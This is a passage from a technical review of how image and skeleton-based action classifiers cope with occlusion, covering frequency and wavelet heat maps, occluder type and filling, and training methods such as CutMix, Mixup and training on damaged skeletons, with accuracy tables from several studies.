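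On the eight-position signal, a single spike at position 2 has half its energy in the wavelet that covers positions 2 and 3, and a quarter in the one that covers positions 0 to 3. The wavelet over the whole signal and the overall average each have an eighth. To predict the squared effect of a change, we again multiply the energies of the classifier's weights by those of the change and add up the products. The table shows this prediction for subtracting 1 at each position, using the classifier that reads position 2.

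| Position of the change | True | Fourier | Haar wavelets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.344 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.344 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.094 |
| 4 to 7 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.031 |

The wavelet prediction is eleven times as high for deleting the spike at position 2 as for deleting the one at position 6, so it ranks the two deletions correctly. But it can't distinguish position 2 from position 3, because the two differ only in the sign of the finest coefficient. For most purposes this would be a small loss, since an error of one pixel is much less serious than confusing distant parts of an image, such as a hand and a foot.

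Evidence from speech also suggests that location matters less within a short stretch. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues describe a speech synthesiser that works on short segments. With the correct amplitudes and all phases set to zero, the speech was highly intelligible, but with the correct phases and equal amplitudes it was almost unintelligible. This is the reverse of the result for whole sentences. When the segments are short, their order already fixes when each sound occurs, so less of that information depends on the phases.

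Local transforms can lose information too. Averaging wavelet energies over all positions discards location. The averages also don't show whether strong coefficients at different scales occur at the same place, as they do at a sharp edge. *Scale Dependencies and Self-Similar Models with Wavelet Scattering Spectra* (2022) explains that complex wavelet coefficients at different scales are almost uncorrelated because their phases turn at different rates. Correlating their magnitudes instead can reveal the dependence. The paper also correlates complex coefficients with magnitudes, which captures part of the alignment between scales.

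A local heat map would be easy to make for skeletons. One would add a weak movement at one temporal frequency to one body part, instead of a wave over the whole body, and record the errors. The map could have shown before the occlusion test whether an adversarially trained network was unusually sensitive to the hands. However, most of its predictive value for occlusion would probably come from testing body parts separately, and only a little from varying the frequency.

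Like every chart made by testing one place at a time, it could also miss harm that appears only when several places change together. For example, a classifier might answer "yes" if either of the two equal spikes is present. It ignores a small change at either position and survives the deletion of either spike, but it fails when both are missing. The harms measured separately add up to zero, whichever transform the chart uses.

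## What does predict robustness to occlusion

An amplitude spectrum doesn't show where an image is damaged, so a better predictor of the harm from occlusion needs other information. It could include how much is hidden, where the occluder is, its shape and filling, and the kinds of damage the model met in training. Hardly anyone has compared these factors with frequency directly. As of December 2026, Tanaka and colleagues' skeleton study appears to be the only one that reports both a Fourier heat map and accuracy under occlusion for the same models. Other occlusion experiments didn't measure spectra, so frequency explanations of their results are inferences.

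### The amount hidden

Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) compared how well networks and people classify pictures in which real objects hide part of the target (*Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*). They cut 88,000 pictures of 23 kinds of animals and objects out of videos, and fine-tuned the networks only on pictures without occlusion. Twenty people each classified 200 pictures from a set of 552.

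| | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% | 84% |
| Swin-B with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% | 82% |
| DeiT-B | 84.2% | 78.3% | 72.3% | 86% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% | 77% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% | 73% |
| CompositionalNet | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% | 65% |

Swin-B and DeiT-B are vision transformers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 are convolutional networks, and CompositionalNet is a network designed to handle occlusion. Mixup trains a network on blended pairs of images. The human average excludes the two lowest scorers.

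When more than half of the target was hidden, the best network scored 2.8 percentage points below people, or about five pictures out of 184. CompositionalNet did worst, although it had beaten convolutional networks in an earlier test on vehicles. Kassaw and colleagues suspect their pictures were too varied for it.

On the full test set, all 14 versions of the networks were 29 to 35 points less accurate when more than half of the target was hidden. A network's accuracy on complete objects therefore predicted its accuracy on occluded ones quite well, and no design helped specifically with occlusion. The pictures at each occlusion level show different scenes, though, so crowding and other difficulties may explain part of the drop.

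For skeleton data, accuracy on complete inputs is a poor guide to robustness to occlusion. In the results Shen and colleagues collected, the graph network CTR-GCN scores 87.5% on complete skeletons and the older ST-GCN scores 80.7%. With the left arm hidden, CTR-GCN drops to 13.0% and ST-GCN to 71.4%.

The amount hidden can be just as misleading, as Song and colleagues' random deletions showed. *SocioGesture* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested graph networks on skeletons with 59 joints, 42 of them in the hands. Accuracy was 81.8% with both hands hidden, but only 12.3% with a random 20% of the joints hidden, or about 12. Again, the remaining joints held enough information for the task, because a network of the same design trained on damaged skeletons scored 91.3% when a random 20% of joints were hidden.

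### Transformers and convolutional networks

According to Kassaw and colleagues, Naseer and colleagues found in 2021 that vision transformers outperform convolutional networks under occlusion, including when squares of a single colour cover some of a picture's patches. Naseer and colleagues attributed this to a transformer's ability to shift its attention to the patches that remain visible. In Kassaw and colleagues' attention maps of a half-hidden tiger, the visible parts of the tiger attend mostly to one another, which fits this explanation.

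In Kassaw and colleagues' results, the transformers' lead under real occlusion seems to come mainly from their higher overall accuracy. ResNet-50 and a plain transformer, ViT-B, are about equally accurate on complete objects in the full test set (79.3% and 80.0%), and they remain so with more than half of the target hidden (46.8% and 47.7%). DeiT-B, which has essentially the same architecture as ViT-B but a better training recipe, reaches 57.4% under the same occlusion. This comparison involves only three networks, but it suggests that training matters more than architecture.

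### What fills the hidden region

Many occlusion tests paste something artificial over the target. Kassaw and colleagues tried five fillings on complete pictures. The table shows accuracy when more than half of the target was covered.

| | Black box | White box | Noise box | Zebra-print box | Pasted object | Real occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54.0% | 50.3% | 46.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% | 46.8% |
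| ResNeXt-50 | 57.4% | 54.7% | 51.4% | 26.7% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| ResNeXt-50 with CutMix | 55.6% | 52.7% | 55.0% | 48.4% | 54.5% | 48.0% |
| ViT-B | 25.8% | 31.7% | 36.6% | 15.6% | 35.4% | 47.7% |
| DeiT-B | 74.8% | 72.8% | 78.5% | 35.9% | 73.1% | 57.4% |
| Swin-B | 78.5% | 72.2% | 77.1% | 76.2% | 69.8% | 59.4% |

The four kinds of box follow the same rules for size and position, yet changing the pattern from noise to zebra print lowers DeiT-B's accuracy by 43 points. Missing information can't explain the drop, because the boxes hide about the same amount. The stripes probably act as evidence for a wrong answer, especially since "zebra" is one of the 23 classes. Counting how many of the wrong predictions are "zebra" would be an easy way to check.

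Frequency may explain a smaller difference, between occlusion with noise boxes and with black ones. Noise boxes contain far more fine detail, and the three convolutional networks trained without CutMix (including VGG-16, which the table omits) score 4 to 8 points lower with them than with black boxes. Swin-B loses only 1 point and DeiT-B gains 4. This would fit with the convolutional networks being more sensitive to high frequencies, but nobody measured that sensitivity here.

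Antonia Marcu and Adam Prügel-Bennett argue in *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification* (2022) that common occlusion tests insert artefacts into the images, and that these artefacts bias the comparison between models.

CutMix, a training method that pastes a rectangle from one picture into another, shows how such a bias could arise. It raises ResNeXt-50's accuracy by 22 points on zebra-print boxes and by about 4 on noise boxes and pasted objects, but lowers it by nearly 2 points under real occlusion. A researcher who tested only with patterned boxes would conclude that CutMix makes the network robust to occlusion, when it may only make the network better at handling pasted rectangles.

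Kassaw and colleagues nevertheless consider artificial occluders good enough for ranking models. Their statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the rankings under different occluders are random, but that is weak evidence when the models range from VGG-16 to Swin-B. With up to half of the target hidden, ViT-B ranks eighth of 14 under real occlusion and last under every artificial kind. Its poor results with boxes contradict the 2021 finding, and the reason for them is unclear.

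A fairer test would separate the harm done by the filling from the harm done by the missing information. One could place the same box next to the target, where any loss of accuracy would come from the box itself, and compare that loss with the loss when the box covers the target. Using several fillings would show whether a model's rank depends on a particular filling. The test should also include pictures with real occluders, because a model can become familiar with boxes.

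### Solid and diffuse occluders

Fences and leaves hide many small parts of an object. Kassaw and colleagues call such occluders diffuse, and measure diffuseness as the average share of an occluding pixel's neighbours that are not occluders. They compared solid grey boxes with grids and slanted lines at equal coverage. Swin-B was nearly as accurate as people when solid boxes hid much of the target, but much less accurate than people under diffuse occluders. At the highest coverage, 70% to 90%, they reported a difference of about 9 points between solid and diffuse occluders.

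That number is uncertain. Five people saw 50 pictures each, spread over three kinds of occluder and four levels of coverage, so each human average is based on only about 20 pictures. Two more or two fewer correct answers would change that average by 10 points.

In a second experiment, a regular pattern of squares covered 25%, 50% or 75% of the picture. At each coverage level, only the width of the squares varied, from 1 to 16 pixels. Squares up to 4 pixels wide lowered Swin-B's accuracy, relative to people's, more than wider ones did. With 16-pixel squares, the gap between Swin-B and people was about as small as with solid boxes. The shape of the occluder therefore matters even when the amount hidden stays the same.

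Frequency gives a plausible explanation in this case. Suppose a checkerboard of single pixels with brightness $g$ covers half of a picture $x$. In row $m$ and column $n$, the result is

$$x'_{m,n}=g+\tfrac12(x_{m,n}-g)-\tfrac12(-1)^{m+n}(x_{m,n}-g)$$

The first two terms are the whole picture at half contrast. The last term is a copy of the picture multiplied by the finest possible checkerboard, which moves its slow variations to the highest frequencies. Such an occluder therefore acts like reduced contrast plus a high-frequency disturbance, and a low-pass filter can remove most of the disturbance. With 16-pixel squares, the strongest waves in the checkerboard complete only seven cycles across a picture 224 pixels wide, so they overlap with the frequencies that show the object. (The derivation is original, and Kassaw and colleagues offer a different explanation.)

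One proposed explanation is the size of the occluders relative to the patches into which a transformer cuts its input. A large occluder covers some patches completely and leaves others clean, so the network can ignore the covered ones. Occluders smaller than a patch can spoil every patch. Attention maps from ViT-B support this explanation, because the model's attention to visible parts of the object weakens as the occluders shrink below the patch size.

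Moving the pattern would help distinguish between the two explanations. Swin-B's patches are 4 pixels wide, so a checkerboard of 4-pixel squares can line up with them and leave half of the patches clean. Moving the checkerboard 2 pixels right and 2 down makes it cover half of every patch without changing its amplitude spectrum. A large drop in accuracy would favour the patch explanation, while no change would favour the frequency explanation.

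Coutinho, Merhab and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing CNNs robustness to occlusions with bioinspired filters for border completion*, tested how well a small convolutional network recognised handwritten digits behind diagonal black stripes. In front of the network they put four fixed filters, each with a stripe in a different direction, to imitate cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. The modified network was trained only on complete digits, but it recognised striped digits better than the original network did, and better than one with four random filters, except under very heavy occlusion.

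Coutinho and colleagues attribute the improvement to the filters completing broken outlines. But each filter adds up neighbouring pixels along a line, and the picture passes through all four in turn, so together they blur it strongly, which would also fill in thin stripes. Comparing the filters with an ordinary blur would show whether their directions matter.

Scattered damage is also worse for skeletons, as Fu and colleagues' test with random joints shows. Malzard and colleagues found the opposite for lost frames, where one long gap did much more harm than scattered ones. The results probably differ because missing joints are replaced with false values, while deleted frames leave none behind. A false joint distorts its neighbours' values at the next graph layer, so a few scattered ones can affect most of the body.

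### The position of the visible part

Dai and colleagues varied which part of the body was visible while hiding about the same amount of it. They simulated a camera with a narrow view by keeping only the joints inside a window, about a quarter of the total. The graph network HD-GCN recognised 23.5% of the actions when the window was centred on the head, 18.8% when centred on the upper spine, and 7.2% when centred on the base of the spine.

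Average visibility is the same, so the amount hidden can't explain a threefold difference. A window around the head is more likely to include raised hands, which matter for many of the actions, while a window around the base of the spine mostly shows the hips. Position is the simplest explanation, though the three windows would also produce different spectra.

The effect of position depends on the network. Dai and colleagues' own network, PartialVisGraph, scored 79.2%, 77.7% and 71.4% in the same three tests. The order was the same, but the differences were much smaller relative to the scores. PartialVisGraph had trained mostly on restricted views, so it learned to use whatever joints were left.

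### Training with hidden regions

The main subject of a photograph is usually in the centre and in plain view, so a network can learn to recognise a cat by its face alone. In *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification*, Fong and Vedaldi (2019) tried to prevent this by showing the network each picture twice in a training step, once complete and once with random squares replaced by the average colour.

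ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.4% to 77.0% when the method hid half of a 4-by-4 grid on average, and to 77.25% with six larger squares. AlexNet, an older and less powerful network, hardly benefited. When training left out the complete copy of each picture, most versions of ResNet-50 did worse than with ordinary training. Fong and Vedaldi tested the networks only on complete pictures. Their result shows that training on occlusion needn't reduce ordinary accuracy, but it doesn't show how well the networks handle occlusion.

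*RandoMix* (2022) tested occlusion by setting blocks of pixels to zero in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Training methods that blend two whole images, such as Mixup, improved robustness to noise but reduced it to occlusion. Methods that paste a region of one image into another, such as CutMix, had the opposite effect. Combining the two approaches improved both kinds of robustness.

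The frequency account gives little reason to expect this. If $x$ and $y$ are two pictures and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1, Mixup adds $(1-\lambda)(y-x)$ to $x$. CutMix adds $m(y-x)$, where the mask $m$ is 1 inside a rectangle and 0 elsewhere. Both changes are mostly low-frequency, as photographs are. The main difference is spatial, because Mixup spreads a weak change over the whole picture, as noise does, while CutMix completely replaces one part of it, as occlusion does.

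Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, measured how modifying an image, such as by adding a black square at a random place, changes the activity in one layer of a network. They then added noise with the same pattern of correlations as these changes to that layer and retrained the later layers on unmodified images. On small images of clothing, this made the network more robust to the black square.

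For most natural modifications, training with noise modelled on one kind gave little or no protection against another. The benefit depended on the correlations in the noise as well as its strength. Under motion blur, correlated noise raised accuracy from 30% to 64%, while uncorrelated noise of the same strength left it at 29%. Robustness seems to depend on a fairly close match between the damage in training and in the test. These results come from a small network and simple pictures.

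### Training and architecture in skeleton models

Fu and colleagues' experiments with 60 actions offer the clearest comparison between training and architecture. In their damaged skeletons, random numbers replace the coordinates of missing joints, and a confidence score of zero marks these joints as unreliable. One version of the network doesn't receive the scores. Another, the gated version, receives them and also uses them to control how much each joint influences the others.

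| Network and training | Complete | Both hands hidden | One arm hidden | Random 20% hidden | Random 60% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without scores, standard | 94.3% | 79.5% | 49.3% | 19.6% | 2.9% |
| With scores, standard | 94.4% | 81.8% | 27.9% | 12.3% | 2.5% |
| Gated, standard | 94.6% | 86.2% | 31.1% | 14.6% | 2.7% |
| Without scores, damaged skeletons | 94.3% | 88.1% | 82.6% | 90.5% | 49.1% |
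| With scores, damaged skeletons | 94.5% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 91.3% | 48.2% |

Training on damaged skeletons raised the accuracy of the network with scores by 54 percentage points when one arm was hidden, while the gate raised it by only 3. Accuracy on complete skeletons hardly changed (94.4% and 94.5%). On Fu and colleagues' own recordings of seven gestures, it fell from 96.6% to 95.7%, a drop well within the variation between people.

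The confidence scores, which show which joints are missing, did not help by themselves. With standard training, they made the results for a hidden arm much worse, perhaps because scores of zero were rare in the training data. After training on damaged skeletons, the versions with and without scores did about equally well in most tests.

An extra loss term penalises the network when its prediction for a damaged skeleton differs from its prediction for the complete one. In the hardest test, with 60% of the joints hidden, adding this term further raised the accuracy of the network with scores, from 48.2% to 61.7%.

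However, the training included the same kinds of damage as the tests: missing hands, missing arms and random joints. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn to handle familiar damage, but not how it would handle a new kind, such as both legs being hidden. Fu and colleagues also trained each version only once, so differences of a point or two mean little.

*Action Recognition in Real-World Ambient Assisted Living Environment* (Zakka, Dai and Manso, 2025) found that training on changes other than occlusion can also improve robustness to occlusion. On a small dataset of ten actions, the network scored 82.5% on occluded skeletons after training without augmentation. Rotating the training skeletons, which hides no part of them, raised this to 90.7%. Adding noise and occlusion to the training raised it to 94.4%, so rotation accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. But the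 test recordings came from a camera angle that was absent from the training set, so rotation may have helped with the new angle rather than with occlusion.

On the dataset of 60 actions, Zakka and colleagues report that hiding the right arm lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 88.6%, a much smaller drop than in other studies. Differences in test procedure may explain some of this. Their test with missing frames has a setting that controls how likely frames are to disappear. At a setting of 0.01, gaps of 50 frames lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, presumably because most sequences stayed complete.

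The best-known architectures for missing joints usually come with special training, so it is hard to judge how much the architecture itself helps. Removing the visibility term from Dai and colleagues' PartialVisGraph lowered average accuracy under restricted views only from 78.8% to 78.4%. The network received restricted views in 90% of its training samples. If the rival networks trained on complete skeletons, as their very low scores suggest, then much of PartialVisGraph's lead over them, which reaches 60 points or more, probably comes from training.

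Shen and colleagues also trained their network, Parts-Mamba, on the same five missing parts that they tested. Its average accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 80.3% for the next best network. Their test with missing frames is more informative about architecture, because for that test they trained Parts-Mamba only on complete recordings. When they set half of the frames to zero in one block, Parts-Mamba scored 53.6% and the best earlier network scored 40.6%.

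Architecture clearly mattered in one of Malzard and colleagues' tests with lost frames. They trained all five networks on complete recordings. The table shows results for three of them with 90% of the frames removed and the gaps filled by interpolation.

| | Complete | Regular gaps | Random gaps | One block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeGCN | 87.2% | 55.7% | 38.3% | 23.0% |
| GCNDevLSTM | 86.4% | 47.9% | 41.5% | 15.2% |
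| LogSigRNN | 76.0% | 62.4% | 49.6% | 23.9% |

LogSigRNN was the least accurate of the five models on complete recordings but the best with scattered gaps. Its summary of each movement's path doesn't depend on the movement's speed, so irregular timing should affect it less. GCNDevLSTM uses related mathematics without the same benefit, so the mathematics alone doesn't explain the result. LogSigRNN also has almost no advantage when the gap is a single block, which leaves little of the path to summarise. Malzard and colleagues didn't test missing body parts.

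### Adversarially trained image classifiers under occlusion

Little evidence exists on whether adversarial training also harms image classifiers when part of the picture is missing. *AugRmixAT* (2022) tested CIFAR-10 networks with blocks of zeros and with blocks cut from other objects. Three adversarial training methods gave little protection against occlusion and could even make the networks less robust to it. This agrees with the skeleton networks' results for hidden arms and suggests that the problem isn't limited to skeletons.

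But the adversarially trained networks' lower accuracy on complete pictures may be part of the reason. One could largely rule this out by scoring only the pictures that both kinds of network classify correctly when complete, as Tanaka and colleagues did for skeletons.

The same networks could then be used for the missing comparison with frequency. One would be trained with Cutout, which blanks out a square in each training picture, and another with Gaussian noise in a square of the same size. One would then make Fourier heat maps for these two networks, a standard network and an adversarially trained one, and measure how much accuracy each loses when the same regions are hidden. If networks with similar heat maps lost very different amounts of accuracy, their frequency sensitivity couldn't explain the difference. If the heat maps did predict the losses, one could move the occluder to see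 whether the prediction holds at every position or only on average.
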